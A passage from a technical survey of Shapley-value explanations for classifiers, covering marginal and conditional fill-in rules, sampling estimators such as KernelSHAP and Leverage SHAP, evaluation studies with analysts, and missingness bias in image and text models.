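Even with a correct causal graph, unobserved common causes can make it impossible to calculate an intervention's effect from the available data. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the effects of all n single-feature interventions can be calculated, so can all 2ⁿ coalition values. This greatly reduces the checking required, but someone still has to supply the graph.

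### The case for explanations true to the model

Most of the dispute is between supporters of the marginal rule, who want explanations to be "true to the model", and supporters of the conditional rule, who want them to be "true to the data".

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional expectations. Since these are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the marginal rule. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was conceptually right and the original definition was wrong. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately.

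Their argument distinguishes an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the classifier. Normally the two match, but anyone with query access can enter whatever they like. Within this technical system, the inputs cause the output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of entering B = 1, one sets that input and leaves the others alone, so they keep their usual joint distribution. In Pearl's notation, with the intervention applied to the inputs and not to the person,

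$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the joint marginal rule. The equation is why people call this rule interventional, and it requires no causal graph of the world.

Sundararajan and Najmi also warn that a conditional explanation may give a large score to a feature the classifier doesn't use. If a fairness rule forbids using that feature, the score could make it look as if the classifier breaks the rule. They tested this with a linear model that used only three of the ten features in data from 442 diabetes patients. The conditional explanation gave nonzero scores to the other seven features, while a fixed baseline gave them 0.

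Conditional scores can also have the wrong sign. If f = 100x + y and the three equally common cases (x, y) are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), raising y always raises the output. Yet y scores about +16.1 in (1, 0) and about −7.9 in (1, 1). Every case with y = 0 has x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that the output is high.

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the axioms should apply to f itself. They prove that, under a few technical conditions, baseline Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy dummy, linearity, symmetry and two further axioms when all five are applied to f. One of the two requires that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the scores. The other requires that if raising a feature's value never lowers the output, it never lowers that feature's score. They also find a gap in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof, which omits symmetry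 as redundant. Adding the features in one fixed order and scoring each by how much it changes the output satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three properties, but the scores differ from Shapley values.

This still leaves the choice of baseline open, and supporters of this side disagree on some points. When f adds two features, equal values of the two can get different scores because the features have different averages. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, since a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output.

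### The case for explanations true to the data

Frye and colleagues' strongest example is a classifier with a hidden dependence on sex. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The new network was just as accurate as the old one and made the same predictions for 98.5% of people. Its average marginal score for sex dropped to zero, but conditional scores were similar for both networks.

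When features are correlated, different classifiers can give the same output for every input that can occur. For example, if other features reveal a person's sex, a classifier can use them in place of the sex feature. Conditional scores depend only on outputs for inputs that can occur, so two classifiers that agree on all of those inputs get the same conditional scores. Their marginal scores can differ because those also depend on outputs for feature combinations that never occur.

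A second experiment used artificial data with 20 features that normally take similar values. In 1% of cases, the first five took opposite values, and a detector learned to flag these cases with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Under the marginal rule, about a quarter of explanations failed to do so at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional rule made far fewer mistakes. The marginal rule mixes values from different records, which breaks the usual agreement between features and creates new outliers.

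Defenders of the marginal rule rightly point out that the second network in the census example had stopped responding to the sex feature, so a score of zero was correct. Conditional scores can't distinguish a classifier that uses sex directly from one that reaches the same predictions through other features, and some auditors need to make that distinction.

The outlier example is harder to answer because the marginal rule gave the most credit to the wrong features, even though the detector worked perfectly. Frye and colleagues argue that marginal scores don't even measure direct dependence in a controlled way, since classifiers may behave unpredictably on unrealistic inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that their baseline method is likely to create such inputs, for instance by mixing black pixels with parts of a photograph.

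Frye and colleagues trained a classifier to predict LSD use from ten yes/no features, mostly about other drugs, and then trained a separate classifier on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched the feature's conditional score in the original classifier, averaged over the data. This supports the claim that conditional scores show which features predict the label. It also means they share retraining's drawback of crediting features that an existing classifier doesn't use.

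Gnasso (2026) concludes in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that the two rules estimate different quantities and that neither is always preferable. This seems right. The marginal rule is suited to learning how the classifier responds to its inputs, and the conditional rule to learning what a feature reveals about the output. For the second purpose, a simple comparison may be clearer than a Shapley value. For example, the approval rates of the lender's classifier, 80% for homeowners and 20% for everyone else, are much easier to interpret than a score of 0.15.

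### Which rule current software uses

The marginal rule is now the usual choice. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the most commonly used open-source packages compute SHAP this way, and that SHAP's original developers switched to the marginal rule because of its causal interpretation.

TreeSHAP, a fast method for classifiers built from decision trees, has two options. Gnasso reports that recent releases default to the marginal rule. The other option, "path-dependent", uses the way training records were distributed among the branches of each tree. Its scores roughly followed the marginal ones in Frye and colleagues' LSD experiment, although it sounds like a conditional method. TreeSHAP requires access to the trees, so someone who can only submit queries can't use it. Those who want conditional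 scores can use a specialised package such as shapr.

### Estimating conditional expectations

In the loan example, conditioning on home ownership requires checking only five records. With continuous features, there may be no other record with exactly the same value. If every value in the instance is unique, the instance itself is the only record that matches any nonempty coalition. Then v(S) = f(x) for every coalition except the empty one, and all features get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this.

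Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, divide the ways around this problem into two families. Methods in the first family draw plausible values for the absent features, query f on the completed inputs and average the outputs. They differ in where the values come from:

- Empirical or kernel methods use records that resemble the instance on the present features. Someone has to decide how close is close enough, and Sundararajan and Najmi found that different cut-offs gave different scores.
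- Parametric methods assume a family of distributions. For two features that follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation ρ, learning that the first equals x₁ gives the second a mean of ρx₁ and a variance of 1 − ρ². Copula methods model each feature's own distribution separately from the dependence between features.
- Generative methods train a model to produce the missing values, for example with trees or neural networks.

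Frye and colleagues' generative method uses a variational autoencoder. One neural network compresses complete inputs into a short code, and another reconstructs inputs from codes. A third network receives only the present features and learns to predict the codes that the first would produce. The method fills in a masked input by drawing a code from the third network and decoding it with the second.

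The second family avoids inventing inputs. The conditional expectation of f(X) given the known features is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. For example, the classifier's outputs for the five homeowners are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the number that best fits them is their mean, 0.8. One can therefore train a regression model to predict the classifier's output from the features in S, and use its prediction as v(S).

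Training a separate model for each coalition quickly becomes expensive. A surrogate is a single model g that handles all of them. Its training inputs are real records with randomly chosen features masked, and its targets are the classifier's outputs for the complete records:

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(X) - g(X_S, S)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Frye and colleagues mark masked features with −1, a value that never appears in their data, so g can distinguish them from real values. A surrogate has a big advantage for someone with black-box access because it requires f's outputs only for complete, real records. The same outputs can be reused for every coalition and instance. But any mistakes the surrogate makes carry over to the scores.

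The same squared error, measured on new data, shows how well a method estimates conditional expectations. It usually can't reach zero, because the remaining features rarely determine the classifier's output on their own.

| Data | Marginal fill-in | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone age | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
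| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The surrogate did best on all four datasets in these tests by Frye and colleagues. On the drug data it almost reached 0.0436, the lowest error possible. It also took about a tenth as many evaluations as the generative model to reach similar precision. But the generative model can be reused for any classifier trained on the same data, whereas each new classifier requires a new surrogate. The figures for marginal fill-in show only that it poorly estimates a quantity it isn't meant to estimate, not that the marginal rule is worse.

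Gnasso uses a copula method to calculate confidence intervals for a feature's conditional importance across a whole dataset. In a simulation with 500 records, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91–96% of the time. The method's assumed form of dependence was correct in that simulation, but it may not be correct for real data.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models have recently made the separate-regression approach much faster. TabPFN, the one Olsen and Christensen tested, was trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a table of examples along with new rows and makes predictions for those rows without further training. To estimate v(S), one gives it only the columns in S, with the black-box classifier's outputs as the values to predict, and repeats this for each coalition.

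Olsen and Christensen compared TabPFN with existing methods on five real prediction tasks, and it had the lowest error on three. On an abalone dataset with eight features, it improved on the previous best method by 3.3% and cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, though it ran on a graphics processor and the older method did not.

TabPFN did worse when the model being explained had abrupt jumps in its output, as models built from decision trees do. Olsen and Christensen describe the gap as small, but it was large on their wine dataset. TabPFN's error there was 0.129 at best, compared with 0.071 for separately trained random forests and 0.145 for a method that ignored dependence between features. Olsen and Christensen recommend choosing a regression model that resembles the one being explained. Someone who can only query a classifier may not know what kind it is, but can compare several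 regression models on held-out records.

TabPFN also performed poorly as a surrogate when absent features were only marked as missing. Its error on the abalone data was several times higher, probably because its synthetic training data contained few tables with whole columns missing. Including masked examples in the input solved most of this problem. The number of coalitions remains a limit, since the largest dataset has only 14 features but 16,384 coalitions.

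### Keeping feature values consistent

Some feature combinations are impossible, not just rare. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a loan classifier that uses both age and life stage, where every age belongs to one life stage. To explain the decision on a 35-year-old, a marginal explainer may keep the age and take the life stage from a 63-year-old, so the classifier receives a 35-year-old labelled "older".

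RelShap draws values as the marginal rule does but allows only combinations that satisfy a list of constraints. Some constraints are functional dependencies, in which one feature determines another. Age determines life stage, for example. Others limit the values a feature can take, such as the currencies available in a region, or forbid certain combinations. RelShap extracts the constraints from the structure of the original database, the query that produced the training table and the data, and a user then reviews them. In the loan example, life stage had the highest score of any feature under KernelSHAP, about 0.23, but scored 0 under RelShap, which ranked age first.

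Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on an artificial model for which the correct answer was known. For real applicants, the model's output depended only on age, but an added term changed the output whenever age and life stage contradicted each other. The contradiction occurred in 31.8% of coalitions with KernelSHAP, 4.8% with a conditional method and none with RelShap. Only RelShap always ranked age above life stage. Since the added term affected only impossible inputs, a method that never produces them was certain to do well. The test shows that such inputs can distort explanations, but not how often real classifiers react to them this way. Impossible inputs are common. On average, standard estimators violated at least one functional dependency in 64–74% of coalitions on datasets where these were the only kind of constraint, and in 68–70% on the rest.

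RelShap is a compromise between the marginal and conditional rules. In the ten-record loan example, every combination of income and home ownership occurs, so RelShap excludes none of them and gives the marginal scores of (0.5, 0). If the two features always matched, RelShap would fill in a high income for every homeowner and give each feature 0.25, as the conditional rule does. It can therefore still credit a feature that the classifier ignores.

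False constraints are another risk. Lee and colleagues warn that a dependency that holds only by chance in a small dataset will affect the explanations. An optional mode that traces rows back to the original database has a similar problem. If only one applicant is 35, that age identifies the person and determines the values of all the other features, so age gets credit simply because it is unusual.

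### How analysts judged the variants

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these differences matter to people who use explanations at work. It compared eight versions of Shapley values with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The versions used a baseline of zeros, a baseline of average values, uniform draws, both marginal rules, the conditional rule, and two rules based on counterfactuals or on records with particular classifier outputs. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including real financial transactions.

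Each participant saw the classifier's score, a bar chart of feature scores and a short written list of reasons, then decided whether the case was risky. They also rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The layout was always the same, and participants didn't know which version they were seeing. For comparison, some cases came without an explanation.

None of the eight versions made participants' decisions significantly more accurate, but three made participants significantly more confident than having no explanation did. The odds of a higher confidence rating rose by 58% with the conditional rule, 55% with counterfactuals and 49% with the average-value baseline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions.

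Participants found explanations clearest when removed features were replaced using the product of marginals, and most confusing when they were replaced with zeros. The product of marginals was clearest even though it ignores all dependence between features. Standard numerical tests of explanation quality didn't predict which explanations people would find clear or convincing. Sparse explanations, which concentrate the credit on a few features, were even associated with lower confidence.

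The results for the conditional and counterfactual versions are less certain than those for the other six. To produce all eight versions quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The predicted top feature matched that of a much slower calculation only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version, compared with 80% or more for the others. Participants judged individual cases rather than the classifier itself, so the study also doesn't show which version would best help an auditor find out whether a classifier uses a forbidden feature.

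## Estimating the scores from a limited number of queries

Suppose a classifier has 20 features and the explainer replaces absent ones with values from 100 background rows. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions, and all but the full one require 100 queries each. Exact Shapley values for a single instance therefore require about 105 million queries, which take 29 hours at a thousandth of a second per query and four months at a tenth of a second. The next instance requires almost all of this work again, because the present features have new values.

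Fast hardware can make a calculation of this size practical. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) ran the SHAP library's exact method on neural networks, using 100 background rows. On a graphics processor, 2²⁰ coalitions took a median of 9 seconds. The processor ran out of memory on anything larger, and every extra feature doubles the number of coalitions.

Most explainers therefore evaluate only a sample of coalitions. With 20 features and 100 background rows, 200 coalitions require about 20,000 queries, less than 0.02% of the full number. Using fewer rows or grouping features into fewer players also reduces the number of queries, but it changes the game whose Shapley values are being estimated. Papers on estimation usually count evaluations of v, so under the marginal rule the number of queries is their figure multiplied by the number of background rows.

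### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value, but uses a random sample of the n! orders:

1. Put the players in a random order.
2. Start with the empty coalition and add the players one at a time, evaluating v after each addition.
3. Credit each player with the change in v when it joins.
4. Repeat this for M orders and average each player's credits.

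Each order requires n − 1 new values of v, since the empty and full coalitions are the same every time. The credits from each order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy efficiency even after one order. They are also unbiased, meaning that they are right on average. If player i's credit has standard deviation σᵢ across all orders, the standard error of its estimated score is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{M}}$$

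In the three-employee company, employee a adds 10 in half of the orders and 30 in the other half, so σ is 10. The standard error of a's score is 1 after 100 random orders and 0.5 after 400. Employee c adds nothing in any order, so a single order gives its exact score.

Under the marginal rule, each order can use one randomly chosen background row instead of all 100. With 20 features, an order then needs 20 queries instead of 1,900, so 20,000 queries are enough for about 1,000 orders instead of about ten. The credits from each order are noisier because they also depend on which row is chosen, but their average still converges to the same scores.

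Each value of v helps estimate the scores of at most two players, the one who has just joined and the one who joins next. KernelSHAP uses every value to estimate all the players' scores at once.

### KernelSHAP as a weighted regression

KernelSHAP approximates the game with an additive one, in which each player contributes the same amount φᵢ to every coalition. It chooses these amounts to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors:

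$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq N} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The function w is the Shapley kernel. It is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the additive game must match v exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee replace the infinite weights with the constraints that the constant term equals v(∅) and the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

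With four players, the weights are:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Why does this regression return Shapley values? Consider two players, i and j. At the best fit under the constraint, the weighted errors over the coalitions containing i must have the same sum as those over the coalitions containing j. Otherwise, moving a little credit from one player to the other would improve the fit. Coalitions that contain both players appear in both sums and cancel out, which leaves coalitions T that contain neither, with either i or j added. Solving for the difference in scores gives

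$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|T|}}\Bigl(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\Bigr)$$

Subtracting one player's Shapley formula from the other's gives the same expression. The regression therefore gives the correct difference between every pair of scores, and the constraint gives the correct total, so all the scores must be Shapley values.

In the company, a earns 10 less than b when each is alone and 10 less when each is with c, so a's score is 10 below b's. Also, a earns 10 more than c when each is alone and 30 more when each is with b, an average of 20, so a's score is 20 above c's. Since the scores total 50, they must be 20 for a, 30 for b and 0 for c.

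This result applies when the regression includes every coalition. In practice, KernelSHAP samples them at random, usually with probabilities proportional to the kernel. It needs at least n + 1 values of v, including those for the empty and full coalitions. If the game is additive, n + 1 suitable values determine the scores exactly. Otherwise, the estimates depend on which coalitions are in the sample.

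### Evaluating coalitions in pairs

A simple improvement is to evaluate the complement N∖S of every sampled coalition S. To see why this helps, split v into two parts:

$$v_{\mathrm{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\mathrm{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement. It has no effect on Shapley values, because it subtracts from a player's credit in one order whatever it adds in the reverse order. It still adds noise to the estimates when samples are unpaired. The odd part can be computed exactly from the scores of a coalition and its complement, so a regression on such pairs can separate the odd part from the even part.

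*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that KernelSHAP with paired samples gives exactly the same scores as a larger regression that also includes a term for every pair of players. With 20 players, the larger regression has 190 extra coefficients, which paired KernelSHAP does not have to estimate.

Pairing can increase the error of estimators that average weighted values of v instead of fitting a regression. Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *Adalina* that pairing reduces the expected squared error of such estimators whenever v(S) × v(N∖S) is positive on average over the sampled coalitions. If v is a probability, this condition holds unless the products are all zero. If v is a log-odds, it can have either sign, so pairing may increase the error.

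### Leverage SHAP

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) changed how KernelSHAP chooses coalitions. In a regression, an observation's leverage measures how much it can influence the fit. They prove that in KernelSHAP's regression, a coalition of s of the n features has leverage 1/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Sampling in proportion to leverage therefore only requires picking a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. The regression reweights the observations to correct for the new sampling probabilities.

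With 20 players, ordinary KernelSHAP draws about 15% of its samples from single-player coalitions and less than 3% from coalitions of ten. Leverage SHAP draws about 5% from each coalition size.

The guarantee covers both paired sampling and sampling without replacement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regression error is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum after a number of evaluations that grows slightly faster than n. The squared error of the scores is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values, where γ measures how badly the best additive game fits v. The guarantee is therefore weaker when features interact strongly.

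Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets. The models were boosted decision trees, so TreeSHAP could supply exact scores for comparison. With a budget of 10n evaluations, the average squared errors on five of the datasets, as a fraction of the sum of the squared Shapley values, were:

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | SHAP library's KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
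| Diabetes | 0.0592 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

The library's version already uses paired samples and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the library's version across all eight datasets. Pairing made a larger difference, cutting Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more.

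### Better approximations of the game

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that KernelSHAP and several other estimators each use an approximation h of the game v, implicitly or explicitly. With m sampled coalitions, the main part of the expected squared error is a variance divided by m. That variance depends on how the estimator samples coalitions and on the gap between v and h. An estimator can therefore improve by using more evaluations, better sampling or a closer approximation. Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, uses a pilot sample to choose both the sampling probabilities and h.

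PolySHAP uses polynomials for h. KernelSHAP has one coefficient per player, and PolySHAP adds coefficients for pairs, triples or larger groups that count only when all their members are present. It then splits each group's coefficient equally among its members. Including every group of up to three players takes 1,350 coefficients for 20 players, and the triples alone take 161,700 for 100 players. The regression needs more evaluations than coefficients, so PolySHAP can include only some of the triples in large games.

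Paired KernelSHAP already accounts for pairs of players, so triples are the first addition that helps. In Fumagalli and colleagues' tests with paired samples, including all triples gave the best results on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. The gains were modest for games with 60 or more players. The closest competitor, Regression MSR, approximates v with boosted trees and corrects for the remaining error. Its good results on tabular data may not carry over to other classifiers, because the models in those tests were also built from trees.

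*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) extends the result about pairs. With paired samples, adding groups of four to a regression that already includes groups of three adds nothing, and the same holds for every odd size and the next even size. The paper's method, OddSHAP, therefore fits only the odd part of v. Each term in the fit corresponds to a group of players T, and equals 1 if S contains an even number of players from T and −1 if it contains an odd number. Replacing S with its complement reverses the term's sign exactly when T has an odd number of members, so OddSHAP can drop the terms for even-sized groups.

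### What Adalina guarantees

Adalina takes weighted averages instead of fitting a regression. It subtracts the average sampled value of v from each observation, which makes the estimates less noisy without changing the Shapley values. Its memory use grows linearly with the number of players.

If v is bounded, the number of evaluations needed for a total error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ is at most proportional to

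$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The total error is the square root of the summed squared errors of all the scores. An earlier bound for a similar method contained log(n/δ) instead of log(1/δ). Li and colleagues removed the n by bounding the errors of all the scores together rather than one at a time.

This guarantee shows how the required number of evaluations grows, but it isn't a practical guide to how many to use. For example, subtracting 0.5 from the probabilities returned by a classifier with 20 features doesn't affect the scores. After that shift, the full formula requires about 490,000 evaluations, almost half of all coalitions, for a total error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Most games need far fewer, but the bound must hold for the worst possible game.

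Li and colleagues tested Adalina on twelve datasets against other methods with low memory use. It consistently did well on related ways of dividing credit that drop the efficiency axiom, but for Shapley values themselves, a version of KernelSHAP that also uses weighted averages was sometimes much more accurate.

### Choosing coalitions one at a time

The methods so far mostly treat coalitions of the same size alike when choosing which to evaluate. When evaluations are expensive, it can be worth using earlier results to choose the next coalition. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v for every coalition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The model assumes that coalitions have similar values if they differ in few players, and it learns how much each player matters. ShaplEIG then evaluates the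 coalition that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values.

With up to 512 evaluations, ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as the established methods on all 15 games, apart from short stretches of some runs. Part of the improvement came from the Gaussian process. The choice of coalitions also mattered, since picking the coalition with the most uncertain value often did worse than picking at random.

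ShaplEIG is slow because it usually refits its model after every evaluation. A run of 2,048 evaluations can take up to 23 hours, excluding the time to evaluate v. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) is 233 to 1,634 times faster, with almost the same accuracy on average. It models only the odd part of v, evaluates coalitions in pairs, and refits only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two.

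On 14 games with budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, ShapleyOG's average rank among seven estimators was between 1.3 and 1.5, and OddSHAP's was between 2.0 and 2.6. ShapleyOG sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many evaluations, but other methods beat ShapleyOG on some games with 20 or fewer players.

Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how long an evaluation takes. When each evaluation took a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. At a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor for the same total time. With 100 background rows, an evaluation takes a tenth of a second even if each query takes only a thousandth.

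The test conditions varied considerably:

| Source | Method | Games | Players | Evaluations of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fumagalli and colleagues | PolySHAP | 15 | 8–101 | n + 1 to 20,000 |
| Li and colleagues | Adalina | 12 datasets | 32–3,072 | 20n to 1,000n |
| Rundel and colleagues | ShaplEIG | 15 | 8–101 | up to 512 |
| Rundel and colleagues | ShapleyOG | 15 | 13–111 | up to 8,192 |

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact scores, so researchers test mostly on small games or on models built from decision trees, where those scores can be computed. The estimators may rank differently on large neural networks.

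### Exact methods that need the classifier's internals

Enumerating all the coalitions requires only queries to the classifier, but faster exact methods usually rely on the classifier's structure. TreeSHAP, for example, uses the branches of decision trees. Regression MSR applies TreeSHAP to trees fitted to v instead, so it still works with a black-box classifier.

Boetius and colleagues' VeriSHAP computes certified bounds on the Shapley values of a neural network. It divides the coalitions into groups, such as those with and without a particular feature. For each group, it traces the possible inputs through the network's layers to find a range that must contain every value of v. Combining the ranges gives upper and lower bounds on each score. It then keeps splitting groups until the bounds are narrow enough or meet.

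On tabular data, it found exact scores for games with up to 2²⁵ coalitions. On one dataset with 2⁶⁰ coalitions, it took 13 seconds to get every score to within 10% of the network's output. It even found exact scores in 34 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, because v was constant across many of the 2⁶⁴ coalitions. But it failed to produce tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features.

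VeriSHAP needs the network's weights to trace inputs through the layers, so someone with only query access can't use it. Its exact scores can still help them by making it possible to test estimators on neural networks. In Boetius and colleagues' tests, Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP, but Regression MSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

### Errors that more queries don't fix

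All these estimators have sampling error because they evaluate only some of the coalitions, and more queries reduce that error. In permutation sampling, the spread of a player's credits across orders gives a rough estimate of its size. For KernelSHAP, repeating the calculation with new random coalitions shows how much the scores vary.

A small set of background rows causes another sampling error. If an explainer for the loan example drew four records and three happened to come from applicants with high incomes, v(∅) would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. Income would then score 0.25 instead of 0.5, even if the explainer evaluated all four coalitions. Reducing this error takes more rows, and therefore more queries per coalition.

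Choosing a value function that doesn't match the user's question is a separate problem from sampling error. Using all ten records eliminates sampling error in the loan example, but the scores still depend on the fill-in rule. Someone who wants to know what they can infer about the output from home ownership needs the conditional rule. An estimator that uses the marginal rule will give home ownership a score of 0, however many queries it makes.

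The benchmarks don't measure this second error, because they compare each estimate with the exact Shapley values of the same v. Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal it either, since the scores can agree exactly across runs even when v is the wrong function for the question being asked.

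## How classifiers respond to masked inputs

A masked feature should carry no information, but most classifiers have no way to represent an unknown value. The explainer therefore has to fill each gap with a replacement value, which the classifier processes in the same way as the original ones. If the resulting input is unlike the training data (off-distribution), the classifier's training gives little reason to trust the output.

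### What fills the gap in tables, images and text

In tabular data, filling in masked features can produce impossible inputs, such as the 35-year-old labelled "older" in the RelShap example or the loan applicant whose high-income feature is set to one half.

Images have no natural blank value, so explainers usually paint over the masked region. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, use a photograph of a freight car, which a classifier labels correctly with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowers the probability to 0.391. Greying out patches of the background and leaving the car visible lowers it to 0.003. If these drops measured lost information, the background would matter more than the car.

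Blurring, by contrast, removes too little information. Across 2,000 images, the average probability of the original class was still 0.32 after the whole image was blurred, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes.

For text, an explainer can delete words, replace them with words from other texts, or replace them with a placeholder. Deletion shifts the positions of the remaining words and can change the meaning. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves "good", which has the opposite sentiment, rather than "good" preceded by an unknown word.

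Replacement words can also distort explanations, as Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022) found with *GrammarSHAP*, an explainer that scores phrases as well as single words. Their replacements for a film-review classifier sometimes included the separator token, which marks the end of a piece of text. This changed the length of the sentence, and the explanations gave the separator a high score. Mosca and colleagues switched to the mask token, a placeholder that language models of this type learn to fill in during their initial training. The false scores disappeared, and the explainer ran 60 times faster because it no longer had to process background data. But the classifier's later training on film reviews would normally include no mask tokens, so a review full of them is still an unusual input. Mosca and colleagues also compared the explanations only by eye.

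### How a patch becomes evidence for a class

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, then labelled the image a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

These mistakes make some sense because photographs of crosswords contain grids of black squares, so a classifier learns to treat such grids as evidence for "crossword puzzle". Its input doesn't include any information that an explainer added the squares. Because the class probabilities add up to 1, a higher probability for "crossword puzzle" leaves less for the other classes, even if the flatworm is still visible.

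Agarwal and Nguyen generated 100,000 masked images by running LIME on 200 photographs. The classifier labelled about 20.5% of them as jigsaw puzzle, maze, or hen-of-the-wood (a greyish mushroom), which are three of its 1,000 possible labels.

Suppose an image has four patches, and only patch a shows the object. The classifier should return 0.9 for the object's class when a is visible and 0.1 when it isn't, so a would have a Shapley value of 0.8 and the other patches 0. But suppose masked patches are black, and two or more of them make the image look so much like a crossword that the output drops to 0.1 even with a visible. Then v(S), the output when only the patches in S are visible, is 0.9 only if S contains a and at least two other patches. The Shapley values become 0.4 for a and about 0.13 for each background patch.

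Half the credit goes to patches that contain nothing relevant, because uncovering them breaks up the grid. With 50 patches and a classifier that tolerates up to nine black ones, patch a would get only a fifth of the credit. More queries wouldn't change this, since these are the exact Shapley values of the game.

### Missingness bias in convolutional networks and transformers

Jain and colleagues call this problem missingness bias, meaning errors caused by how an explainer represents missing features rather than by the loss of those features. They compared two kinds of image classifier on 10,000 photographs, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so masked pixels still need values. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each one into a token, which is a list of numbers. It can process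 any number of tokens, so an explainer can drop the ones for masked patches.

With a quarter of the image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. When removing tokens changed the transformer's prediction, the new label was usually still related to the original one.

The bias made LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 close to useless. Jain and colleagues repeated the explanations with eight different mask colours, and the top-ranked patches for different colours agreed little more than random choices would. Blacking out LIME's top-ranked patches changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than blacking out random ones. LIME did clearly better than random choices for the transformer.

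Training ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out greatly reduced the bias, but retraining produces a different classifier from the one being explained. Dropping tokens keeps the original transformer but requires access to its internals. Someone who can only submit queries has to black out patches instead. Blacking out patches caused less bias in the transformer than in ResNet-50, but more than dropping tokens did.

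These results suggested that missingness bias was mainly a problem for convolutional networks. But *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) reports it in a vision transformer that detects brain tumours. The transformer correctly detects a tumour in one scan, but blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when the masks avoided the central patches where tumours are most likely to be.

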